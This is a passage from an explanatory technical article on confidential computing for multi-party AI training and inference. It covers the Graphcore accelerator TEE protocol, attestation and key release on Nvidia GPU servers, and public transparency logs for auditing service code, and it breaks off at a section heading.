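The manifest's timetable for the three-party job, with its synchronisation points 0 to 6, shows where these keys are used. The developer's starting weights, which Vaswani and colleagues leave out of the example, would be another input stream.

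At point 0, the controller has opened all three packages, which gave it keys 0, 1 and 2, and has derived key 3 (`k_save`) and key 4 (`k_m`) from the nonces. Until the job ends, keys 3 and 4 stay in the engines that encrypt outgoing data.

The cores load the program at point 1. At point 2, the host divides the buffer among four streams, one for images and one for labels from each hospital, and training begins. Points 3 and 5 only add more batches under the same keys.

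When the cores write the checkpoint at point 4, a short unencrypted note records how far the job has got in each stream, so that the host can restart from the right place. The note reveals how much of the data the chip has read, but the host could have counted that anyway.

After point 6, the host stores the encrypted model until the receivers collect it. When the job ends, the controller erases the cores' memory, disables the keys and resets the chip.

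A receiver can also be another TEE that will run the finished model. The same arrangement works for inference if the model has a few fixed users, each with their own key. Each encryption engine can hold only 16 keys, so for a large, changing group of users, Vaswani and colleagues suggest running a front-end server in its own TEE to collect requests and re-encrypt them in batches under fewer keys.

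### When the host departs from the protocol

If the host swaps the manifest before attestation, the job stops at point 0 because the controller cannot open the hospitals' packages. Saving the packages from an honest job and reusing them in a second job with a different manifest also fails, because the controller makes a new key share for the second job and the old packages do not open under the new wrapping keys.

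If the host replays old data by delivering the first batch again at point 3, the key is right and every tag is valid, but the first frame causes an exception because its IV belongs to a frame that the cores have already read. If the hospital has changed its key since last month's job, data from that job fail even earlier because the tags don't match.

Old checkpoints are harder to handle. If the job is to resume from checkpoint 3, the cores detect any attempt to load checkpoint 2 instead. But the host can claim that checkpoint 2 was the last one saved. The attestation report then correctly shows that the job will resume from checkpoint 2, and hospitals that were offline have no record of a later one. Vaswani and colleagues do not solve this problem, since that would require storage that the host cannot roll back. If training is deterministic and the checkpoint contains everything the program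 needs, repeating the work should produce the same weights, so the parties mostly lose time.

A host that ignores the key schedule only makes decryption fail, which stops the job. The schedule covers only the keys for incoming data, so the host cannot make the chip encrypt the finished model with key 1, which the first hospital knows.

The 2022 version adds a hardware check. The compiler can divide the buffer into up to 17 regions, one for unencrypted public data and each of the others with its own key. Before each transfer, the encryption engine confirms that the address is in the selected key's region. This would catch some wrong settings before the chip used the wrong key.

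### Speed on the test board

Vaswani and colleagues trained three image classifiers, ResNet-20, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, each named for its number of layers. The training data was 50,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. They trained each model with and without protection, using one accelerator at 900 megahertz out of a possible 1,400. They give the training times for ResNet-110, and the times for the other two can be calculated from the images processed per second and the 32 passes through the data.

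| Model | Images per second without protection | Images per second with protection | Training time without and with protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58 s, 92 s | 34 s (58%) |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 181 s, 207 s | 26 s (14%) |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 1,089 s, 1,123 s | 34 s (3%) |

The extra time is about half a minute for all three models, so the slowdown of less than 5 per cent in the paper's summary is true only of the largest. Vaswani and colleagues attribute 40 per cent of the extra time to setting up the TEE and attesting it, 43 per cent to launching the job, including loading the keys, and 13 per cent to erasing everything at the end. Encrypting and decrypting the data took only 4 per cent, a second or two. In the 2022 version, the team attributed almost all of the delay to slow loading of settings into the encryption engines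 and expected better firmware to fix it.

Half a minute is less than 0.05% of the running time of a day-long job. That estimate is reasonable for a model that fits on one chip. A larger job would also have to encrypt the traffic between chips and might change keys more often, and the experiments did not measure the effect of either.

The team also trained the same models on 48 cores of an AMD server processor with SEV-SNP. The protected accelerator was 13 to 17 times as fast. Most of that speedup comes from the accelerator itself, since the ratio without protection was 12 to 20, but the speedup explains why the parties would want a TEE on the accelerator and not only on the processor.

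### What the prototype leaves out

Apart from the missing check on the binary, the most serious gap is that the security controller is a separate chip and sends the keys to the accelerator over unprotected connections on the board. The operator has the board in its own building and could read the keys there with the right tools. The design is supposed to withstand an operator with physical access to the server, but for this prototype Vaswani and colleagues had to assume that nobody tampers with those connections. They propose building the controller into the accelerator chip in a later generation.

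The tests never used the unencrypted links between accelerators, because the software supports only one of the two on the board.

Because the prototype puts all streams into a single key region, the program, the data and the finished model presumably all had the same key in the tests. The IVs were still unique, so the encryption was sound. But the team did not measure the separation between the hospitals' keys that the whole protocol is meant to provide.

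Resuming from an encrypted checkpoint does not work yet either, so nobody has tried out `k_load` or the rules for old nonces.

The controller's firmware also has a weakness, because its second layer holds the card identity key. A malicious version of that layer could issue a certificate for firmware that isn't running, but only if it carried the manufacturer's signature. Vaswani and colleagues describe a safer variant in which only the unchangeable first layer can access the key, though they left it out of the prototype to keep that layer simple. They tested that the new circuits behave as specified, and in 2022 left a thorough attempt to break them for future work.

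### What became of the design

Graphcore had the chip made in 2020 with the security circuits built in, and they take up less than 1 per cent of its area. The board was a development model, and in 2023 the team still wrote that "significant work remains" before production.

Microsoft, the most obvious customer, had gone by then. It had been the first buyer of Graphcore's first chip in 2018, according to Toon's *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (2026). The two companies also had a deal to put Graphcore's processors into Microsoft's cloud. In October 2022, five months after the first version of the design, UKTN's *Graphcore loses Microsoft deal as key investors write down stake value* relayed a report in The Times that this deal had been scrapped. Only one of the four people listed at Graphcore in that first version still worked there when the 2023 version came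 out.

SoftBank bought Graphcore in the summer of 2024. Harold (2026) writes in *Europe's AI chip moment* that the company had been struggling commercially and is now receiving new investment. Toon puts its staff at almost 1,000. *EnclaveX* (June 2026) still lists Graphcore's processors beside Nvidia's as accelerators with TEEs, but Nvidia's was the only one coming into large-scale use when *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared the accelerators' TEEs.

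At least one later design also trusts only the accelerator. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) describe such a TEE for Huawei's Ascend 910A. They know of only two earlier designs that put no trust in the host, Graphcore's and one for reprogrammable chips. Of the 14 systems they compare, only Graphcore's and their own support several parties who distrust one another.

Dhar and colleagues nevertheless call Graphcore's design impractical for large models, because it needs new hardware and a compiler in a "clean room", and nobody can work with the chip interactively. The hardware complaint is fair because, although the new circuits are small, a cloud operator cannot add them to chips it already owns. Dhar and colleagues changed only software, including the accelerator's firmware, and ran language models with up to 13 billion weights. They report a slowdown of 0.03 per cent, for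 inference only, on a model with 8 billion weights.

Compiling everything in advance rules out interactive work. That objection to the compiler is weaker in the hospitals' case, because advance compilation also gives them a fixed binary and manifest to compare before they release their keys. On the Ascend chip, host software divides the model into tasks and sends them to the accelerator, which has to check that the host hasn't added any tasks of its own.

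Nvidia's GPUs, by contrast, need a second TEE on the server's processor. Software inside that TEE attests the GPU and sets up the encrypted connection to it. The TEE contains an entire virtual machine, so parties who rent such a server have to agree on an operating system, a driver and much else besides the program they want to run.

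## Matching workload configurations on GPU servers

On a GPU server, a driver in the processor's TEE sends the GPU commands that specify the next operation and where the data is. Whoever controls the driver could also make the GPU copy the scans elsewhere. The hospitals therefore have to agree on everything inside the processor's TEE and on the state of the GPU.

### Two TEEs and two reports

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes two ways to get secret data into a protected accelerator. In the first, which the Graphcore design uses, only the accelerator has the key, and the server passes on data it cannot read. In the second, software in a processor TEE decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator.

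Servers with Nvidia's GPUs work in the second way. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes how data reach the GPU through a buffer outside the processor's TEE. A scan arrives encrypted in the virtual machine inside the TEE, where the program decrypts it with the hospital's data key. The driver then encrypts it again under a key shared with the GPU and puts it in the buffer for the GPU to read. The host has access only to encrypted data, but the scan is unencrypted in both the virtual machine and the GPU, so the hospital needs a report from each.

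*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, describes a GPU report much like the one from Graphcore's controller, signed with a key that depends on a built-in secret and on the firmware. The report identifies the GPU's firmware and driver but not the training program, so the hospitals need evidence of the program from the processor's side.

The two reports have to be bound together. Otherwise, the operator could combine a genuine report from the virtual machine with a genuine report from a GPU in another server, and connect the virtual machine to an unprotected GPU. Intel's TDX, for instance, leaves 64 bytes in its report for custom data, enough for a hash. The software in the virtual machine can request a report from the GPU it is connected to and put the hash of that report in this field, so that the processor's signature covers both.

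Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are drafting a common format for the result of such a combined check on Microsoft's cloud. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) expect a relying party to release its secrets only if the verifier trusts every component and has established that the components belong together. One field records whether the components are provably bound, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, so a hospital should withhold its data if the value is missing.

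The draft assumes that the hardware stays the same after the check, so the operator must not be able to add a GPU later. It also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Large training jobs normally split a model across several GPUs that constantly exchange results, so the draft does not yet cover such jobs. Kostal and colleagues kept the assumption about direct links in their July 2026 version.

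Cocoon's *GPU Confidential Computing*, documentation for a network of protected GPU servers, describes another way to combine the checks. A script in the virtual machine requests a GPU report during start-up and halts the process if the report fails. If the processor's measurement covers that script, a client can rely on the processor's report for both checks. Cocoon currently allows only one GPU per virtual machine.

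### The list of things to match

Operators usually run such jobs with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across the servers in a data centre. The developer packs the training program and its libraries into a container image, and Kubernetes assigns it to a server. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, starts each group of containers in its own virtual machine inside a TEE, so neither the server's operating system nor Kubernetes can read the virtual machine's memory.

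Nvidia bases its 2026 reference architecture for protected GPU servers on this project. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists what an installation has to record:

| Layer | Settings to record | Who provides or confirms them |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Model, BIOS version, management firmware | Server manufacturer |
| Processor TEE | SEV-SNP or TDX, firmware version, BIOS settings | Server manufacturer and the platform's security owner |
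| GPUs | Model, number, firmware, confidential mode switched on | Nvidia and the server manufacturer |
| Virtual machine | Hash of the system image, kernel version, launch policy | Provider of the confidential computing software, and the operator |
| Nvidia software | Driver version, with the driver only inside the virtual machine | Nvidia and the operator |
| Container image | Hash and signature, encryption of the model, no remote login | Model provider and application owner |
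| Network | Permitted incoming and outgoing connections | Operator and security team |
| Key release | Broker version, policy, reference values | Provider of the confidential computing software, and the key-release authority |

The host still has to send requests to an agent inside the virtual machine to start the containers. Without restrictions, it could also request a command line beside the training program, so the launch policy lists the requests that the agent may accept. Confidential Containers' *Policies* explains that the host supplies this policy in a block of start-up data whose hash becomes part of the hardware's evidence. A hospital can therefore compare the policy's hash with its own reference value, just as it does with the program's hash.

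The network settings limit where a faulty or malicious program can send data. In Nvidia's template, the virtual machine accepts connections only from an approved gateway and can contact only the key broker, the image registry and the source of Nvidia's certificates.

The template also includes tests that must fail, in which the operator tries to start the job with an altered system image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired certificates, or a request for a command line. Hospitals could insist on seeing these tests run with a dummy key before they give the server a real one.

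The list is much longer than the Graphcore manifest, and Nvidia doesn't expect every party to inspect everything on it. Under Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties can agree on signed images, measured builds, network paths, logging rules and a key-release policy without unrestricted review of one another's source code. Nvidia adds that installations with high security needs may still require source review or reproducible builds, especially if the code handles regulated data, which include patients' scans.

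Without a review, the hospitals know only that they all approved the same package, and Nvidia lists a malicious image from the model provider among the threats its architecture does not stop. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are stricter and want every party to be able to audit the source code. They warn that one party's control of the build is "enough to break the assurance". The developer and the two hospitals therefore need the rule from the Graphcore design just as much on a GPU server, though each hospital now has to review and build a whole container image, and perhaps the system underneath it.

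### How a key broker decides

On Graphcore's chip, each party examines one report and sends its keys directly to the chip. On a GPU server, a key broker usually does this automatically. It is a service that stores keys and releases them to a TEE whose evidence satisfies a policy. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a sequence for a company that wants to run its model on somebody else's servers:

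1. The model provider builds and signs the container image, encrypts the model and writes the policy for releasing its key.
2. The provider of the confidential computing software and the operator register reference values for the virtual machine, the launch policy, the container image and the GPU.
3. Kubernetes chooses a suitable server, which starts the virtual machine.
4. An agent in the virtual machine gets a fresh random number from the verifier and collects evidence from the processor and the GPU.
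5. The broker has the evidence compared with the reference values and applies the policy. It refuses old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
6. If everything matches, the broker sends the key over an encrypted channel, and the program decrypts the model in protected memory.

The second step is a risk for the hospitals because the operator helps to register the reference values. An operator who can choose the expected hash can register the hash of a doctored image, and every later check will succeed. Elsewhere in the same architecture, Nvidia gives the reference values to a separate key-release authority and leaves the approved measurements to the model provider. Neither arrangement gives the hospitals any control. They should treat values from the operator or the developer as proposals to check against values from their own builds.

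The broker in Nvidia's architecture is Trustee, which the Confidential Containers project develops. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes its three parts. The Key Broker Service receives requests and releases secrets, the Attestation Service examines evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the expected values. Two policies control the release of secrets. The attestation policy defines how to compare evidence with reference values, and the resource policy defines which secrets each workload may receive.

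The Confidential Containers project warns that Trustee's default resource policy accepts evidence from any genuine TEE, with no guarantee about the software inside. A hospital that kept this default would release its data key to any program the operator ran in a genuine TEE, even one the parties had not agreed to. The built-in "affirming" policy instead requires the evidence to match the reference values.

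The project's sample rules for this stricter policy check only the processor's result. A hospital that copied them would release its key even if the GPU had failed its check, so it has to add a condition for the GPU. Nvidia's template requires both results, and Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes a version of Trustee that creates separate attestation policies for processors and GPUs.

The parties also need to fix the version of the broker. Nvidia points out that the setup file in Trustee's release 0.21.0 downloads the latest version of each component, which may not be the version in that release. Two hospitals that install the broker from that release a month apart could end up with different software. Nvidia recommends replacing "latest" with exact identifiers.

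### Giving every owner a veto

If the two hospitals and the developer store their keys with one broker, its administrator can release all the keys by changing the policy. Nvidia lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its architecture cannot stop.

The simplest remedy is for each party to run its own broker, with its own key, reference values and policy. Trustee suits this because the Confidential Containers project describes it as a service that typically works on behalf of the workload provider or data owner. The program in the TEE then has to request a key from each of the three brokers. If the first hospital's broker does not release its key, that hospital's scans stay encrypted, even if the other two brokers release theirs.

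This veto covers only the hospital's own scans. The developer could still go ahead with the second hospital's data, unless the agreed program stops when a key is missing. In the Graphcore protocol, by contrast, the keys for the checkpoints and the finished model depend on a secret from every party, so the others cannot derive those keys if one party withholds its secret.

Each party must also decide where to keep its broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for a key service:

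- A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an intruder with the owner's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt everything.
- A server that belongs to the owner avoids this risk, though the owner then has to secure it and write software that validates attestation reports correctly.
- A key service inside the TEE never lets the key out, but some virtual-machine TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes such a service hard to build.

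A hospital that distrusts the operator cannot use the operator's key service, so it would normally need a server of its own.

*Perun* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) describes a shared broker that still leaves each owner in control. The broker, called a policy manager, runs in an SGX TEE, and all the owners attest it before using it. It generates a separate key for each owner's data or code inside the TEE, so no person ever sees the keys. Each owner submits a signed policy that contains its public key and specifies whose computation may use its data. The training program's policy contains a hash of the code, which the manager uses to identify the program. The manager accepts a change to a policy only if the policy's owner signs it, so the administrator can't relax the first hospital's rules.

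*Perun* predates GPUs with TEEs, so to use a GPU, the owners had to trust the server's operating system. A security chip confirmed that the system ran only signed software. The policy manager would be just as useful with today's GPUs, but it is one more program that everybody has to review.

### What a matching report leaves out

The container image must also match, but the hardware does not necessarily measure it. *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, from the documentation for Nvidia's federated learning software, explains that the chain of trust ends by default at the kernel, the core of the operating system. The measurement therefore leaves out user application code and files on disk, so two virtual machines can have the same measurement and run different training programs.

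On AMD's SEV-SNP, the hash covers even less by default. It includes the firmware that starts the virtual machine, but it includes the kernel, its start-up options and the initial file system only if the person launching the machine turns on the `kernel-hashes` setting. The hospitals therefore need to know which items went into the hash before they compare it.

Nvidia FLARE extends the chain with a small program called InitApp, placed in the initial file system so that the hardware measures it. InitApp runs before the training program and sends the processor's report to a broker. If the report matches, the broker releases the key to the encrypted disk that stores the training program. Without that key, the host cannot put a different program on the disk. A second attestation then covers both the processor and the GPU before the workload starts.

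This protects the disk from the host but not from the person who prepared it, who in the example would be the developer. Nvidia FLARE's designers assume full trust in that person and in the machine used for the build. The hospitals would do better with a hash tree, which condenses all the blocks of a disk into one top hash. If the top hash is among the measured start-up options, the measurement covers every file, and a hospital that has built the same disk can check it.

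FLARE deliberately leaves parts of the disk open to the host. It keeps local settings, including privacy policies, in an unencrypted section that the host can change before launch, and it writes application logs that the host can read. This makes sense in federated learning, where each hospital runs its own server and needs to configure it. But on a shared machine, the operator could weaken a privacy setting without changing the measurement, and a dishonest program could write scans to the log.

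Nvidia warns that environment variables and configuration files from Kubernetes remain untrusted unless they arrive as protected secrets, and that an operator can attach malicious storage to the virtual machine. For example, if the training script reads its output folder from an environment variable, the operator could change the variable to an unencrypted folder without changing the container image's agreed hash. The parties should write such settings into the image or into the start-up data that the hardware measures.

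### Measuring what happens after launch

Even a complete measurement describes the program only as it was at startup. If the code that opens image files has a bug, a specially prepared file could overwrite part of the program's memory and take control of the program without changing the measurement.

*EXIA*, presented by Huang, Kao and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, also measures the inputs. Its premise is that every attack of this kind begins with data the user did not intend to send. A recorder inside the TEE receives each input from the host, hashes it, adds the hash to a running total and only then passes the input to the program. The total depends on the order of the inputs. The recorder has higher privileges than the program, so a hijacked program cannot change the total. After receiving the result, the user calculates the total for the inputs they meant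 to send and compares it with the recorder's.

The delay is usually small. Training a 124-million-weight language model took 0.47 per cent longer. For two small image classifiers, training took 0.4 to 5.9 per cent longer and inference 0.5 to 18.3 per cent longer, depending on the batch size. Huang and colleagues built versions for AMD's SEV-SNP and for Penglai, a TEE for RISC-V processors.

The verifier has to know all the inputs to calculate the expected total. This works for public datasets, for a single user's data, or for users willing to share their data with one another, but the two hospitals are not willing to share their scans. Since the recorder hashes each input before adding it to the total, they could in principle exchange lists of hashes instead, but they would also have to agree on the exact order in which the program reads the scans. The comparison also happens too late to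 prevent a leak, because a hospital that rejects a model after an attack still cannot get back scans that a hijacked program has already sent out.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness of launch-time reports. In federated learning, a hospital might skip an agreed step on its own premises, such as removing personal information from the records, and a report from the start of the job would not reveal the omission.

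VerifiableFL creates a signed record of every step, with hashes of the input data, the code and the output data. The output of one step is the input of the next, so an auditor can link the records into a graph from the original datasets to the finished model. If a hospital skipped the cleaning step in the third round, the graph has no record of that step.

Guo and colleagues designed an environment for this, called an exclave, that protects the computation from changes but does not keep its data secret. Software in an exclave holds no signing keys, so an attacker who reads its memory cannot forge a record. True exclaves need changes to the chip makers' firmware. The team tested a variant with slightly weaker security on existing AMD hardware, where training throughput fell by less than 12 per cent.

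The method suits hospitals that keep their scans on site, because each hospital operates its own machine. On a rented server, the operator could read everything if the parties used only exclaves, so they would also need an ordinary TEE.

### Jobs that run on many GPUs

The Graphcore team never measured how much encrypting the traffic between chips slowed the work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports figures for eight of Nvidia's recent GPUs. A training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, a difference of 13 per cent. For a model of similar size that uses only some of its weights at a time, the difference was 11 per cent. The whole slowdown came from encrypting the data that the GPUs sent one another, and the calculations themselves were as fast as before. With 8-bit numbers instead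 of 16-bit ones, the difference rose to 24 per cent, so the paper recommends 16-bit numbers for protected training.

If a job needs several servers, each must check that the others are running the agreed software before it sends them data. If every pair of servers does this directly, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of servers, and 100 servers form 4,950 pairs. *Careful Whisper* (2025) presents a protocol in which servers share the results of their checks. Under ideal conditions, the work then grows only linearly with the number of servers, but each server has to rely on checks made by others.

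Asad and colleagues give the task to a central service that itself runs in a TEE. It attests every server and issues a certificate to each one that passes, and the servers then accept one another's certificates. In one of their configurations, each server checks container images against a signed list of permitted programs. The hospitals would then need to control the list, because whoever signs it can approve another program later.

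The parties also need to know which servers are taking part. HAIC's *Beyond the pod* (2026) describes a system in which each virtual machine's attestation report includes a full map of the connections. A relay inside each virtual machine carries all its traffic and starts only after the certificates have arrived, so no data can flow earlier. A hospital could compare this map with the agreed one and notice an extra machine.

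After attestation, the servers still have to encrypt everything they send. *Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) uses a hardware-isolated component to attest the other servers and exchange keys with them, and a small program in the virtual machine's kernel to handle the traffic. On jobs spread over several machines, this took 6.1 per cent longer than unencrypted communication, compared with 62 per cent for systems that handle the traffic outside the kernel. Each packet needed about 6 microseconds of extra processing, and a cluster of 100 servers was ready in under 1.5 seconds. Because the kernel enforces the encryption, the parties also have to measure and match the kernel and the small program.

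### Services with many clients

When the model is finished, the developer might offer it to hundreds of clinics. The clinics will join and leave, and their scans must stay secret from both the developer and the operator. Vaswani and colleagues suggested a front-end server for such a service. It is also an option with GPUs, because GPU servers already have a processor TEE that can run it.

Asad and colleagues put an attested front end between the clients and the servers. A clinic checks the front end's attestation report, which also covers the public key for the connection. The front end decrypts the request and sends it over an encrypted connection to a server that has passed attestation. The driver on that server then encrypts the request again for the GPU.

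A clinic that does not want the front end to read its scans can encrypt them for the servers. It doesn't know which server will be free, so it encrypts each scan once under a new random key, then encrypts that key separately for every server in the pool. Each server adds about 64 bytes to the request, or 6.4 kilobytes for a pool of 100, far less than a scan. The central service signs the list of the servers' public keys, so the clinic does not have to attest all 100 servers for every request.

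The clinics also need to know which program receives their scans. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general program that loads any model and contains no secrets, so that everyone can read its source. The developer sends the encrypted weights separately, and a key service releases the decryption key after attestation. The developer can then replace the model without changing the program or the clinics' reference value. Because that value stays the same, a clinic can check which model is running only if the program also reports a hash of the weights.

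*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection on a single H100, an older Nvidia GPU, reduced throughput by 17.7 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights and 21.1 per cent for one with 30 billion. Users of the smaller model waited about 21 per cent longer for an answer, and users of the larger one up to 30 per cent longer.

According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Apple plans to use Nvidia's GPUs to expand Private Cloud Compute, its protected service for AI requests from customers' devices. Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on business customers' premises. *One Layer of the Onion* (Lilly and Wisehart, 2026) describes how WhatsApp runs users' workloads in TEEs on AMD processors and controls which programs may run on the servers around them.

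A hospital with an IT department might rebuild a container image to check its hash, but someone sending a message from a phone won't. Most clients of a service this size have to rely on other people to inspect the program, for instance through a public log of its reference values.

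## Recording the code in a public log and auditing it later

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue that even specialists cannot avoid trusting others by reviewing and recompiling an entire cloud service, including its libraries and build tools. Even a complete review would not show that the code is safe, because reviewers overlook critical flaws for years. Providers also update cloud services often, commonly every week and sometimes urgently to close a security hole. If every user had to review a fix before it was deployed, all of them would keep using the vulnerable version in the meantime.

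One proposal is for providers to register all code for their services in a transparency log, and for clients to refuse to send data to code that isn't in it. A provider can still release a malicious version, but doing so leaves a permanent, signed record that anyone can examine later. Few organisations can afford a thorough audit, but a single audit benefits every user because they all rely on the same log.

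The model for logging code publicly is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The logs held more than ten billion certificates by 2023. Browser makers can remove an organisation from their lists of trusted issuers if it issues certificates in breach of the rules, and they have done so.

### Claims and registration policies

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call their log the Code Transparency Service. Each entry is a claim, a statement about a piece of software signed by a party called the issuer. A claim from the developer might contain the hash of a container image, a version number and the tag of the source code. The cloud operator can register a claim for each version of the software it adds to the virtual machine, a chip maker can do the same for its firmware, and a security firm can register its review.

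The service applies a registration policy before it adds a claim. The basic policy checks only that the claim is well formed and that the signature belongs to the named issuer. Stricter policies automate part of an auditor's work. For a new release of an open-source project, the service can require that the release comes from the main branch, that an authorised manager has signed it, and that the code repository enforces two-factor authentication. For a compiled binary, it can require a claim for each input and a copy of the source in storage outside the provider's control. Later auditors will need that copy because nobody can recover a program from its hash.

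These checks establish who released a program and what it was built from, but auditors still have to judge whether it is harmless. For example, the checks would not catch a training script that hides scans in a model's weights.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, has since turned the general design into an Internet standard. The standard requires the operator of a log to register the policies as entries, so that an auditor can see which rules applied on any given day.

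### Receipts

After registering a claim, the service returns a receipt proving that the claim is in the log. The provider can attach the receipt to its software, and clients can check the receipt without contacting the service.

Receipts rely on a Merkle tree, the same kind of hash tree that can condense a disk's contents into one top hash. If the log contains eight claims with hashes h1 to h8, the service joins each neighbouring pair of hashes and hashes the result, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78. It does the same with those four to get h1234 and h5678, then with those two to get the root, which it signs.

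The receipt for the third claim contains the signature and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The client hashes the claim itself to get h3, and then computes:

`h34 = H(h3 || h4)`

`h1234 = H(h12 || h34)`

`root = H(h1234 || h5678)`

If the signature is valid for this root, the claim was in the log when the service signed. Changing one character of the claim would change h3 and therefore the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the receipt, so a log with ten billion entries needs 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes.

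The prototype could register 1,550 claims per second and produce 5,100 receipts per second on each processor thread. That is about 134 million registrations a day, far more than any one cloud provider would need for its software releases. The number of users hardly matters, because each client checks its receipt locally.

### What a client checks before sending data

When a client connects to a service, it first checks the chip's certificate and the attestation report, as any relying party does. Before sending anything confidential, it also checks that the provider has signed a claim containing the same hash as the report, and that a valid receipt shows that the claim is in the log.

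A hospital that follows the compile-and-compare rule computes its reference value from code it has read, but here the client takes the value from the provider's claim. The client's only added assurance is that the provider has made the same claim in public.

That assurance helps protect against attacks on a single user. A provider could, perhaps under government pressure, send one person's requests to a version of the program that secretly forwards them to somebody else. The answers would look normal, so the victim would have no reason to suspect anything. With a log, the provider has to register the special version where any auditor can find it.

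A claim stays in the log forever, so a receipt alone does not stop the operator from running an old version with a known flaw. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose two remedies: providers can issue claims that expire unless renewed, or the service can issue new receipts showing that no later claim has replaced the old one. If the operator fetches such a receipt every day, a client can be sure that the operator's version was the latest no more than a day ago.

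The latest release can be less safe than an older one. *Transparency has value*, by the engineer deeglaze, describes a release 1.1 that adds a feature and a bug to a sound release 1.0. A user who can read the source may have good reason to stay on 1.0, but a strict rule requiring the latest release would forbid this.

### Who watches the log

The log's operator could also cheat by showing the hospital a log that includes the malicious version and the auditors one that doesn't. The hospital's receipt would then be signed evidence of the fraud, but somebody has to compare it with the auditors' copy. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) gives this job to monitors, programs that follow the log and exchange what they receive from it.

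Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues run the service itself in TEEs, so that its operator cannot easily bypass the registration policy. Microsoft notes that in its own version of the service, a malicious operator could still restart the log from an earlier copy after a breakdown and drop the later entries. Clients should therefore keep their old receipts and check that a restarted log still includes the claims those receipts cover.

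Even an accurate log is useful only if someone examines the software it lists. The 2024 framework defines three levels of scrutiny. At the lowest level, the provider's own reviewers sign an endorsement before release. The middle level adds outside reviewers, who may receive the source in confidence, rebuild the binary and register a signed certificate. At the highest level, the provider publishes the source for anyone to review. In a survey of more than 800 non-experts, trust rose with the level of scrutiny. This gives companies a commercial reason to pay for reviews, though it isn't evidence that the software is safe.

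Confidential outside review could help a developer that cannot show its script to the hospitals because its whole business is a new architecture. The hospitals would have to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, but they could hold the reviewer to a signed certificate.

The framework lets providers release a version before it is certified, so that urgent repairs aren't delayed. The provider promises in its endorsement that an outside reviewer will certify the version by a certain date, and a client can check automatically whether the promise has lapsed.

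Auditors can overlook flaws for years after release, just as reviewers can before it, so the argument against universal review also weakens the case for later audit. The framework cites Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two severe vulnerabilities in widely used software whose source was public. Auditors have more time than users waiting for an update, and after an incident they know what to look for, but a program's leak of scans may never be noticed.

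### What AI services publish

Apple has built the best-documented service of this kind. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) explains that the company publishes the measurements of all code on its servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists tools that let outside researchers check the log's consistency, download the binaries and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, where they can also modify and debug it. Apple publishes the source of only some security-critical components, including the one that creates and checks attestations, so researchers cannot rebuild the whole system from source, though they can inspect all of it as machine code. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious findings.

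Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in 2026 a researcher used Apple's virtual environment to find a flaw that undermined the service's privacy guarantees, and Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. The audit found the flaw after Apple had already released the software.

Apple also gives itself up to 90 days after logging a binary's measurement to publish the binary, or less if an update becomes available sooner. Until it does, users' devices may be sending data to a version that no outsider can examine.

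In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would expand to Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple promised to publish all binaries for this expansion too, and to keep an append-only record of the hardware. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google have developed open-source host software that outsiders can inspect.

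Nobody can tell from a software log whether Apple sets up its servers properly, so the company uses a conventional audit to check this. Ernst & Young's examination for the year to April 2026 appears in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026).

Google relied on an outside auditor for the first release of its Private AI Compute service and left other ways to check it independently for later. Users had to trust the auditor's judgement of the design. Tinfoil (2025), a much smaller provider, has GitHub's servers build its code and record the result in Sigstore, a public log for software signatures. Its client program, which can run in a browser, fetches the log entry and compares it with the attestation report.

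Microsoft now runs the Code Transparency Service as a product called Signing Transparency, using the prototype's open-source code. So far it covers four of Microsoft's own services, including the log itself. According to Microsoft, a log entry typically identifies the source version and the build, and includes the measurement of the binary. IOActive's *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft’s Signing Transparency* (2025) describes an outside test that found one medium-risk problem, which Microsoft fixed before the test ended.

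### A malicious version discovered a week later

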